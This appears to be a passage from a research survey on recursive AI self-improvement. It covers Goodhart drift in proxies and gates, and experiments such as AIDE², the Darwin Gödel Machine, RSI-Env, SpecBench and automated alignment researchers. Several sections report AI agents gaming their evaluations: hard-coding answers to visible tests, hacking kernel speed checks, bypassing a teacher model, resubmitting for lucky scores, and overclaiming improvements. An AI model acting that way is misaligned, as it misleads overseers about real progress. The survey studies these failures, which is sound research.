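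The obvious defences don't work either. If a gate could flip coins and be wrong at most a third of the time, a slower program could work through every possible sequence of flips and return the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate without coins, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret helps against an opponent who needs the code to write the bad candidate. But the bad candidate still exists, and an opponent who sees enough accepted and rejected changes can learn to predict the gate. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person.

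The theorem matters less for a working loop than it first appears to. It applies equally to a gate that fails on one candidate in a trillion and a gate that fails on half of them, and in the small model one wrongly accepted change would hardly affect ρ, the real share of each gain. The bad candidate also has to predict the gate's verdict and then sabotage itself, which a proposal is unlikely to do by accident. This becomes less far-fetched as agents gain access to their own test logs.

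### Six tasks and a time limit

Real gates give each candidate a time limit and look at a finite number of proposals, and with these restrictions Moser and colleagues recover the guarantee. In their Theorem 3, the gate generates every proposal, runs it up to the time limit and picks one that beats the current version, if there is one. It never returns a false improvement. The self-defeating candidate no longer works because it has to run the gate inside itself. The gate runs many programs up to the time limit, so it takes longer than the limit, and the candidate times out.

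But "improvement" now means a higher score within the time limit, so the gate is perfect only for a proxy. Moser and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows how badly that can turn out. The version below has six tasks. The true score counts the tasks a program eventually solves, and the timed score counts those it solves within the limit. The original program solves all six, but none within the limit.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Timed score | True score |
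|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes the system faster at one task but causes it to stop attempting another. The gate detects only the gain, because the abandoned task already had a timed score of zero. After three accepted updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 3 and the true score has halved.

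This can happen without deception. None of these programs refers to the gate or predicts its decision, and a proposer could produce them simply by cutting slow routines to save time. The loss is also easy to detect. With a time limit long enough for the slow solutions, the same four versions score 6, 5, 4 and 3, which shows that the loop is making them worse. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend an occasional test with a larger budget. They leave open how fast drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of those tests.

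This kind of drift cannot continue forever. Every task a program solves in time also counts toward its true score, so the timed score can never exceed the true one. If the loop continues past the last row and raises the timed score to 6, the true score must also return to 6. Drift can do lasting damage only if the proxy gives credit for things that aren't real, as a faulty grader does, or leaves out something people care about.

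### When the test leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a proxy that includes only some of the qualities people value, in a world where limited resources force trade-offs between those qualities. Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. They leave out well-being, which is extremely hard to measure, and diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement quality.

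Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. (These starting values are only for illustration.) An optimiser that raises the proxy then passes through the following states:

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
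| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy tracks true value well through the second row. By the third, the entire gain in true value is gone, even though the proxy has risen sevenfold. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by 0.14 points while lowering true value by 1.86.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this pattern is general. If an optimiser pushes any fixed, incomplete proxy as far as it will go, true value eventually falls below any given level, provided two conditions hold. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state, which is typical when every quality has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted quality must be able to fall low enough to do that much harm. In the table, nothing falls below zero, so the damage ends at 14.14.

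A self-improvement loop may escape this result because the model assumes a fixed limit on resources. A better algorithm can reduce the resources needed to acquire every skill, which in effect raises the limit. If the limit in the example rose from 100 to 400, a system that cared only about the proxy would end up with 14.14 each for revenue and engagement quality and nothing for the other two qualities. Its true value would be 28.3, above the previous maximum of 20, while a perfect system would reach 40. However far the limit rises, the specialised system gets 71% of the possible value, so neglecting the other qualities reduces the gains without stopping them.

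But this depends on adding the four qualities together. If true value were their product, the specialised system would score zero under any limit. If an AI research system's excellent coding can't make up for having no idea which results to trust, its progress on the proxy is worth very little, however fast it is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that changing the proxy along the way can prevent the loss. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and builds a new proxy from the qualities where a small increase currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. In the example, those are always the lowest qualities, so the right proxy at the start is revenue and engagement quality. When all four qualities reach 5, no pair has priority and the person switches the optimiser off. The true value is then 20, which is the highest possible in this example. In general,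 the method guarantees improvement up to a point but not the best outcome.

This gives refresh some theoretical support, but under demanding assumptions. The optimiser may lower an omitted quality only to raise a measured one. Without this assumption, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch the optimiser off immediately. It must also move slowly enough that the ranking of the qualities doesn't change between two checks. Automation makes this harder because it speeds up the optimiser but not the person. The person also has to know which qualities matter most at the moment, which is easier than writing down the whole goal but still requires a view of real value that doesn't come from the proxy.

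### Why large errors matter more than frequent ones

A proxy that omits nothing can still contain errors, and selection favours candidates whose errors raise their scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model this by writing each score as the real value plus an error. They find that the outcome of strong selection depends on how common very large errors are relative to very large real gains. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are rare but not *very* rare. The distribution of wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike that of human height.

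A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose one candidate in 10 brings a real gain of at least 1 point, one in 100 at least 2 points, one in 1,000 at least 3, and so on. Independently of the real gain, one score in 100 contains an error of at least 1 point in the candidate's favour. In the thin-tailed case, errors become 100 times rarer with each further point. In the heavy-tailed case, the chance of an error falls only with the square of its size, so one score in 400 has an error of at least 2 points and one in 10,000 has an error of at least 10 points. The table gives the average real gain among candidates that reach a given score.

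| Lowest score accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average real gain, thin-tailed errors | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Average real gain, heavy-tailed errors | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A stricter gate is always better when errors are thin-tailed, but with heavy-tailed errors it helps only up to a score of about 2, and a gate set at 10 does hardly better than picking candidates at random. A real gain of 10 points occurs once in 10 billion candidates and an error of that size once in 10,000, so nearly every candidate that scores 10 does so because of error. Both cases look the same at a score of 1, where most testing would take place.

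In the heavy-tailed case, a faster loop can therefore do worse. About one candidate in 76 scores at least 2. A loop that tries about that many candidates per round and keeps the best does quite well, but one with the computing power to try 10,000 will usually pick an error. The larger search would find results like the one-parameter AdderBoard model described earlier.

The outlook is much better when real gains and errors both follow a bell curve. If the errors are independent of the real gains and have a quarter of their variance, 80% of a high score is real on average, however strict the selection (this follows from a formula in Majka and El-Mhamdi). This is the tax from the small model, with ρ fixed at 0.8. It is also the benign form of Goodhart's law, since the average real gain keeps rising even as the score becomes almost useless for ranking the top candidates.

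El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rule of thumb for the bad case, where errors are heavy-tailed and the real value has a maximum. If score and value have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule is far too pessimistic when real gains are heavy-tailed too. In one of their examples, the rule predicts that harm begins when selecting about one candidate in 256, but it actually begins at around one in four million. If real gains have the heavier tail, the score becomes an excellent guide to value among the top-scoring candidates. The history of AI research might fit this last case, since a few ideas, such as the Transformer, mattered far more than the rest.

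### Which kind of error do AI systems have?

There is little direct evidence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward models, which are networks trained to predict how much people would like a piece of text. Developers use them to train language models, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The paper proves that this penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward model. For example, a language model that behaves normally in 99 answers out of 100 and exploits a 1,000-point error in the other raises its average score by 10 points without becoming more useful. The penalty can be tiny because the model's behaviour has changed so little.

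In the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, however, the scores looked mostly thin-tailed. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts by a chat model came close to a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues then searched for text with abnormally high scores. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the chat model would practically never have written it. This is mildly reassuring, but both reward models were small by today's standards, and they measured the scores, not the errors themselves. A loop that grades programs with automatic tests may also have quite different errors, because one trick can pass every test at once. A percentage score limits the size of such an error only by capping every candidate's score, including that of a real breakthrough.

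Most of these calculations also assume that errors are independent of real gains, which is doubtful, since an agent that games a test has usually not solved the problem. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption. When errors and real gains follow bell curves, the good result still holds as long as the real gains vary more than the errors. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors tend to go with the smallest real values, and stronger selection then drives the real value down to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail of the errors is *less* heavy, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome when errors and real gains are dependent.

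A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows a similar failure in a less abstract example. A recommendation algorithm learns from users' answers, but its designers underestimate how addictive the content is. They try 100,000 settings of the algorithm. Although the designers' measure has a strong correlation of 0.8 with real satisfaction, the setting that does best on their measure scores only 986 for real satisfaction, while the best available setting scores 56,539.

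*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws the most pessimistic conclusion from this mathematics. It argues that the harmful case is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI because the error can grow in every direction that the proxy leaves out. It also calls for a limit on how strongly developers optimise such systems, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. The paper argues for this default but does not prove it, and if the tails are unknown, they could also be thin. The breaking point may still be detectable when a loop reaches it, if scores on a held-out test start to fall while the loop's own score rises. However, the held-out test may leave out the same things as the proxy.

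### A model in which the proxy wears out

The tail results describe one selection from a fixed set of candidates. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, models repeated updates instead. Each update moves the system a small step, and an alignment coefficient measures how well that step follows the direction of real improvement. Chojecki calls the coefficient ρ, but it is a here, to keep it apart from the ρ of the small model. The rest of each step is noise, partly from generating attempts and partly from judging them. On average, a step improves the system if

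a > (s/2)(a² + N)

N is the noise variance divided by the squared strength of the real signal. The quantity s is the step size times the curvature, which measures how quickly the best direction changes. With s = 0.1 and N = 4, the coefficient has to stay above a critical value of about 0.2.

Chojecki then assumes that the coefficient shrinks as the system learns to exploit its judge. If it starts at 0.8 and loses 0.02 per round, it reaches the critical value of 0.2 after 30 rounds. A refresh, such as new human data or a stronger judge, would raise the coefficient back towards 1 and allow more rounds. Reducing judging noise alone helps less. If half the noise comes from judging, averaging four independent judges cuts the critical value to 0.125, but the coefficient reaches that after only 34 rounds. The model also implies that judging must improve as gains become harder to find. If the real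 signal halves while the noise stays the same, N quadruples and the critical value rises to 0.8.

This is a useful way to think about a loop, but the decay is, as Chojecki says, a heuristic assumption. The mathematics doesn't force the coefficient to keep falling, and the model gives no reason to think it more likely to do so than to level off. If it levelled off at 0.3, the loop in the example would keep improving indefinitely. Chojecki does derive the inequality, and a loop that satisfies it should improve on average, given some assumptions about the noise. A loop that fails it has no such guarantee but may still improve.

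### From possible drift to a rate

None of these results determines the rate of drift. Theorem 1 needs a single bad candidate, the chain of six-task programs was constructed deliberately, and the tail results depend on a distribution that hardly anyone has measured. Chen and colleagues also note, against the sceptics, that none of the impossibility theorems in their survey limits what bounded self-improvement can achieve together with human direction. They think this combination is arguably what leading AI companies already practise.

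A more practical approach is to allow a gate some mistakes but limit their share of the accepted updates. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) built a gate called TRUST that does this, described in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. It compares the candidate with the current version on one validation question after another, and accepts the candidate once the evidence passes a threshold that depends on an error budget for the whole run. Gao and colleagues prove that, on average, the share of accepted updates that are worse than their predecessor by more than a set tolerance stays below a chosen limit. The proof assumes a known bound on how much repeated use of the same questions inflates the candidates' scores.

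The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the main experiments, the limit was 30% and the tolerance was 10 percentage points, so an update that lost 9 points would not have counted as a mistake. In practice, TRUST did much better than the guarantee required. Gao and colleagues let agents rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflows for 30 rounds, using two language models and three benchmarks, and then scored them on 300 held-out questions per benchmark. On average, 2.78% of the updates that TRUST accepted brought no improvement on the held-out questions, compared with 45.59% for a greedy gate, which accepts anything that scores higher on the validation questions.

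Yet the greedy loops still improved a great deal. Across the six combinations of model and benchmark, they gained an average of 23.6 points, compared with 24.8 with TRUST. A gate that was wrong almost half the time therefore reduced the total gain by about a twentieth. The shortfall was larger in some combinations, including one where the greedy loop gained a third less. Greedy loops also rose quickly and then lost some ground, with an average worst fall of 5 points. Thirty rounds are too few to tell whether such losses would eventually cap the gains.

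The experiments also show that cautious gates can reject many real improvements. Gao and colleagues tested two older gates that limit the chance of making even one mistake in a whole run. One of these never accepted an update, so it made no mistakes, but its agents learned nothing. TRUST accepted only 11 to 21% of the real improvements, while the greedy gate accepted 38 to 60%. The held-out questions came from the same benchmarks as the validation questions, so the experiments could have missed a decline, in any of these loops, in a skill that those benchmarks don't test.

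## What happens to real capability when a loop is run and checked from outside?

The theorems on gates do not establish how fast drift happens, so researchers have to measure it. In 2025 and 2026, they ran several loops and checked the results on held-out tests. The gains remained almost intact in some loops and disappeared in others.

### A research agent that rewrites itself

The fullest account comes from Weco AI, a company that sells AI research agents. Its paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), describes AIDE², a system of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a number to improve, such as the accuracy of a model that the program trains. The agent edits the program repeatedly, sees a public score after each attempt, and submits one solution once it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer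 loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code.

The inner agent sees a public score, but the gate tests each solution on private data and averages the results over tasks from three fields: machine-learning engineering, optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and the design of harnesses (the code around a language model that controls its prompts, memory and tools). A rewrite becomes the new version only if its private score beats the best so far, so an inner agent gains nothing by overfitting the public score. About a quarter of the rewrites that the gate graded and rejected had beaten the current version on the public score, so a gate without private data would have favoured them.

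The main run took eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, the gate accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own human-built agent, the result of two years' work, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs made progress, but the gate accepted only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

Most of the changes would be familiar to any programmer. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and copied the whole history of the run into every prompt. The final version divides its attempts among five strategies, regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution, and works from a short summary. On held-out benchmarks, its typical prompt was between a seventh and a fiftieth as long as the original's, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

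The private grade is still a proxy, because the outer loop selects on it, and the highest of 99 noisy grades probably overstates how good the winning agent is. An accepted rewrite raised the grade by about 0.011 on average, while Srikanth and colleagues regard differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. The final agent's code also includes a patch to part of its own evaluation. On one task, a single failed test case crashed the entire scoring script, and the patch prevents this. The repair was honest, but it may account for some of the rise in the grade, and an agent that can patch its own evaluation could also do so dishonestly.

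### Did the gains hold on other tasks?

Srikanth and colleagues tested three versions of the agent on four held-out benchmarks. Higher is better in every row.

| Held-out benchmark | Original agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
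| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The gains extended beyond the tasks that produced them. The first three benchmarks used different tasks but covered kinds of work that the loop had also selected on, while weather forecasting was a new kind of work. In forecasting, both improved versions found nearly the same changes to the model in every attempt, while the original agent found comparable changes in at most one attempt out of three.

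The comparison with the human-built agent is less impressive than it looks. On the programming contests, the human-built agent did no better than the unimproved one. On FML-Bench, the improved agent led the human-built one by 0.3 points, which is well within the margin of error.

The first five of the seven rewrites came within 47 steps and account for practically all of the improvement on three of the four benchmarks. The last two raised the grade again but clearly helped only with programming contests. A falling ρ could produce this pattern, but so could chance or a benchmark with little room left for improvement, and two checkpoints are too few to tell these explanations apart.

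The gains also depended on the language model inside the agent. With a larger budget, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench in the final agent, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original agent. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 did about equally well in the original and final agents. Some of the rewrites may therefore make up for weaknesses that stronger models don't have.

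Srikanth and colleagues also checked for reward hacking, which the grade did not measure. The agents had to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then used the kernels to train complete models, and counted a case as hacking if the kernel crashed or kept less than half of its speed-up there. The hacking rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% after 47 steps and 32% after 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

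Out of 38 cases, this is a fall from 21 to 12, and a lead of three over the human-built agent. Each agent also had only 20 steps per kernel, and an earlier Weco study, described below, found much more hacking after 100 steps than after 10.

### Is a better agent also a better improver?

An intelligence explosion also requires each version to be better than the last at producing the next one. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with what they call the ignition test. They let the version from step 47 drive the outer loop in three runs of 50 steps, and the human-built agent drive it in three more from the same starting point.

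The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. The language models stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can only show how much better an agent can become at using a fixed model.

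The history of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent from the first section, suggests that coding well and improving agents well are only loosely linked. Twice in the ancestry of the best agent, a version scored lower than its parent. A rule that kept only versions scoring higher than their parents would have eliminated the lineage that produced the best agent.

The designers of a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's own score is a weak guide to the quality of its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the system therefore rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This measures the right thing but takes time, because a new agent has no descendants or test results on which to base a rating. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) tries to fill this gap by predicting the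 value of a code change before anyone runs it.

Transfer tests of the Darwin Gödel Machine gave mixed results. The loop had selected its best Polyglot agent on a sample of 50 tasks, where the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same agent on the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared even though the tasks were of the same type, which is typical when the best agent is chosen on a small test.

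Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the other way. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved there. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent and 50.0% for the agent that evolved on SWE-bench. The loop may have learned more from SWE-bench because its tasks are broader. They can require changes to several files in a large project, whereas Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a single file.

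The gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% against 19.0% for the original agent, and with OpenAI's o3-mini it scored 33.0% against 23.0%. All of these checks covered only coding, and *Hyperagents* notes that the machine's fixed routine for proposing changes limits it in other fields. In a separate experiment on false statements by the model, one agent improved its score by defeating the check instead of fixing the problem.

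### Gains in one ability and losses in another

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) let an agent retrain its language model as well as rewrite its harness, whereas AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine left their models unchanged. Each run started with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and had ten rounds of up to three hours each. The controlling program accepted any update that worked technically, whether or not it was an improvement. In most runs, the agent had only a broad goal and needed to invent its own tests, while Qu and colleagues measured the results on four benchmarks it could not see. The table shows the change in benchmark scores, in percentage points, when the agent tried to improve itself.

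| Goal | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition maths (AIME 2026) | Computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | +8.0 | +3.3 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning | +4.0 | 0.0 | −5.7 | −2.0 |
| Use of tools | +5.0 | +16.7 | +2.2 | −2.0 |
| Knowledge | −12.2 | +13.4 | −6.8 | +6.0 |

Every run with a goal improved on a benchmark close to that goal, but every run also got worse at something else, although the instructions told the agent to preserve its other abilities. In the knowledge run, a rewritten harness raised the agent's SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. The updated agent then wrote 48 training examples and retrained its model on them, which raised the score to 88%. Judged by SimpleQA alone, the agent was steadily improving itself, but its score on science questions fell from 65.2% to 53.0% over the same run. This resembles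 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of an incomplete proxy, in which the optimiser raises measured qualities by reducing unmeasured ones.

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. AIME 2026 has only 30 questions, so 3.3 points is one question, and 2.2 points on Terminal-Bench is two tasks. Qu and colleagues also made only one run for each goal. But the drop in the science score amounts to about 24 questions out of 198, which is harder to attribute to chance.

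Access to the target benchmark didn't reliably help. When the agent could request its score, it reached 18.0% on Terminal-Bench, its best result there, but on SimpleQA it fell from 82.0% to 65.6%. Seeing a score is of little use if the loop isn't required to reject a version that scores worse.

Qu and colleagues also let two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, do the improving. Neither consistently got better results than the small model got by improving itself. The stronger models stopped after 1 to 7 hours, compared with 25 to 29 for the small model, which may explain part of the result. Still, it is another sign that a model with more general ability isn't necessarily better at improving agents.

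### How the gap grows with the size of the job

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), another Weco study, tested coding agents on writing 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. These loops improve a program and leave the agent unchanged, but they select in the same way. The agents could run visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, so a correct program would pass both sets. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test needed all three in one query.

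Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores never exceeded 21 percentage points in programs of fewer than 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 in programs of more than 25,000 lines. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated the gap.

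The worst kind of failure occurred on a task to build a C compiler. One agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same run later produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search ranked the table higher because it passed more of the visible tests. Such deliberate tricks were rare. Far more often, features worked individually but failed when used together.

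Close human supervision narrows the gap between visible and hidden test scores but doesn't remove it. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude had written under continuous supervision, guided by a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests in SpecBench and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In nearly all of its failures, it accepted faulty C programs that it should have rejected. The suite used during development had tested only whether valid programs worked.

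Better visible tests only partly solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task shrank from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests with conflicting requirements for the same code.

An earlier version of the study, included in the paper as an appendix, measured how the gap changes during a run. Agents worked on kernels, and the test of real value was again the speed of training a complete model. The share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

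This is direct evidence that drift builds up as selection continues. It is weaker evidence of a cap, because the figures count tasks and don't show how large the real gains were or whether they were still growing. In the same study, the agents sometimes had to review their own runs for signs of hacking. One form of this review reduced hacking on kernels from 78.5% to 59.1% but increased it on contest problems from 44.1% to 64.8%.

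### Models that mark their own work

The easiest score to obtain is a model's own judgment. In one common method, the model answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority, so nobody needs to know the correct answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training pushes the model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong.

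Such training can help at first and then stall. Suppose that on 70 questions out of 100, the model's most likely answer is right, and the model gives it 60% of the time. On the other 30, the most likely answer is wrong, and the model gives the right one 30% of the time. It starts with an average of 51 correct answers. Training raises this to 70 by making the model always give its most likely answer, which also eliminates its occasional successes on the other 30 questions. Its answers then no longer vary, so it has nothing left to learn from. If training on one question doesn't affect the answers to others, the score can't rise above 70.

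*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that self-training can improve the model's majority answers, which raises the limit on how far the model can improve. In longer runs, however, accuracy on held-out tests peaked and then collapsed, just as the reward the model assigned itself rose sharply.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that, after 846 training steps, still worked through science problems and reached the right results, but gave 0 as its final answer to every one. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

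In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), models rewarded by a vote among their own answers collapsed sooner when they gave 16 or more answers per question. A reward based on the model's confidence remained stable, but the model hardly improved.

The method can also work, but researchers have not settled when. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that this depends on whether the errors have something in common. Scattered wrong votes can largely cancel out over a batch of questions, so the model still moves in roughly the right direction. When a model learns to answer 0 to everything, the errors all push the same way and do not cancel.

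An agent's opinion of its own work makes an equally poor gate. In an experiment by Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, an agent edited a website to attract more sign-ups from simulated visitors. It claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them sign-ups failed to rise. Park and Choi compared three gates, with three runs of six rounds for each:

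- When the loop trusted the agent's own claims, average sign-ups rose from 33 to a peak of 95 and then slid to 77.
- When a stronger model judged the changes from the text and code, sign-ups ended at 87. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made things worse, and it rejected more than a third of the real improvements.
- When the gate used the simulated sign-ups themselves, they reached 113.

The last figure is not an independent check, because that gate used the same simulation to make its selections. On another task, where success was visible in the finished work, the judging model made no such mistakes. Even with the gate that accepted everything, sign-ups more than doubled, partly because the original page had obvious, easily fixed faults. A nearly useless gate therefore wasted much of the effort but did not prevent progress, at least over six rounds.

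### Do the gains survive in production?

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 were closer to how AI companies build models. In both, Claude did alignment research, which is research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the first, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker model as its teacher. A method scored 0 if the student only matched its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could have with perfect teaching. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days, and the copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more.

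They had developed their methods on chat data. The best method still scored 0.94 on maths but 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths and made coding worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement.

That trial tested only one method and used simple scoring, so it could have missed a modest gain. But Anthropic observed that its automated researchers tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data. Some cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries.

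*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a second experiment with a stricter design. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve all of them, because the combined score was a geometric mean that fell to zero if any one failed to improve. A method also failed if it significantly damaged a model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

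For all ten kinds of behaviour, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the researchers' agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, with few exceptions, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

The agents tried to cheat here as well, in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of those, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. This is deliberate regressional Goodhart, and a gate that keeps the highest score rewards it.

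The production test left the main question open. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But both figures come from the automated audit whose score Sonnet 5 had been optimising, so this was not a held-out test. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

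### Which designs kept their gains?

Each percentage below is the gain on the outside test divided by the gain on the score used for selection. The percentages are rough because they also depend on how hard the two tests are. Where the scales differ too much, the table gives the direction of change instead.

| Loop | Score used for selection | Outside check | Share of the gain that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
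| AIDE² | Private grade on three kinds of task | Four other benchmarks | Gains on all four |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50 Polyglot tasks | Full Polyglot benchmark | 69% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | Polyglot | 49% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 50 Polyglot tasks | SWE-bench | 19% |
| RSI-Env, knowledge goal | None; the agent devised its own tests | Four benchmarks | Gains on two, losses on two |
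| SpecBench, worst C compiler | Visible tests | Hidden tests | None |
| Self-training by majority vote | Agreement among the model's answers | Held-out questions | Gains at first, then a collapse |
| Alignment researchers, first experiment | Chat data | Maths | 97% |
| Alignment researchers, first experiment | Chat data | Coding | 48% |
| Alignment researchers, first experiment | Chat data | Claude Sonnet 4 in production | None detected |
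| Alignment researchers, second experiment | Three to five benchmarks for each behaviour | Unseen benchmark | Gains for all ten behaviours |
| Alignment researchers, Claude Opus 4.8 | Automated audit | None | Unknown |

Variety in the selection tests is the best-supported explanation for why gains generalise. AIDE² and the second alignment experiment both selected on several different tests and kept gains on every unseen benchmark. Comparing separate studies can't prove that variety was the reason, because they differ in too many other ways. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested it directly by reducing the number of benchmarks to one, and the gains stopped generalising.

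Hiding the gate's test data from the agent also seems to help, because the agent can't store the answers in a table if it never sees them. But a hidden test can still be too narrow. A separate safeguard is a firm limit on damage to other abilities. The second alignment experiment rejected methods that crossed such a limit, whereas agents in RSI-Env were only asked to preserve their other skills and often failed.

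Real gains also tended to survive in shorter runs, which makes the best results harder to interpret. Kernel hacking grew between step 10 and step 100, and self-training looked successful until it collapsed. AIDE² accumulated only seven accepted changes, and its results may be good partly because it stopped there.

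## Can new tests be made as fast as old ones stop being informative?

A loop that runs much longer than AIDE² will need new tests. In the small model, a refresh takes only two rounds and removes all the drift from the proxy. Real refreshes may be slower and may leave some drift in place.

### How long does a test last?

Even a fair test becomes less informative with use, because each score reveals a little about the particular questions in it. For example, a system that knows none of the answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions could submit 100 sets of random guesses. Nearly all would score within a point or so of 50%, and the luckiest would get about 51.3%. The system could then reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, making all 100 sets slightly better than chance on this test, and take the majority answer to each question. These majority answers would score about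 53%. Starting from 1,000 sets they would score 60%, and from 10,000 sets 79%, but the system would still score 50% on new questions.

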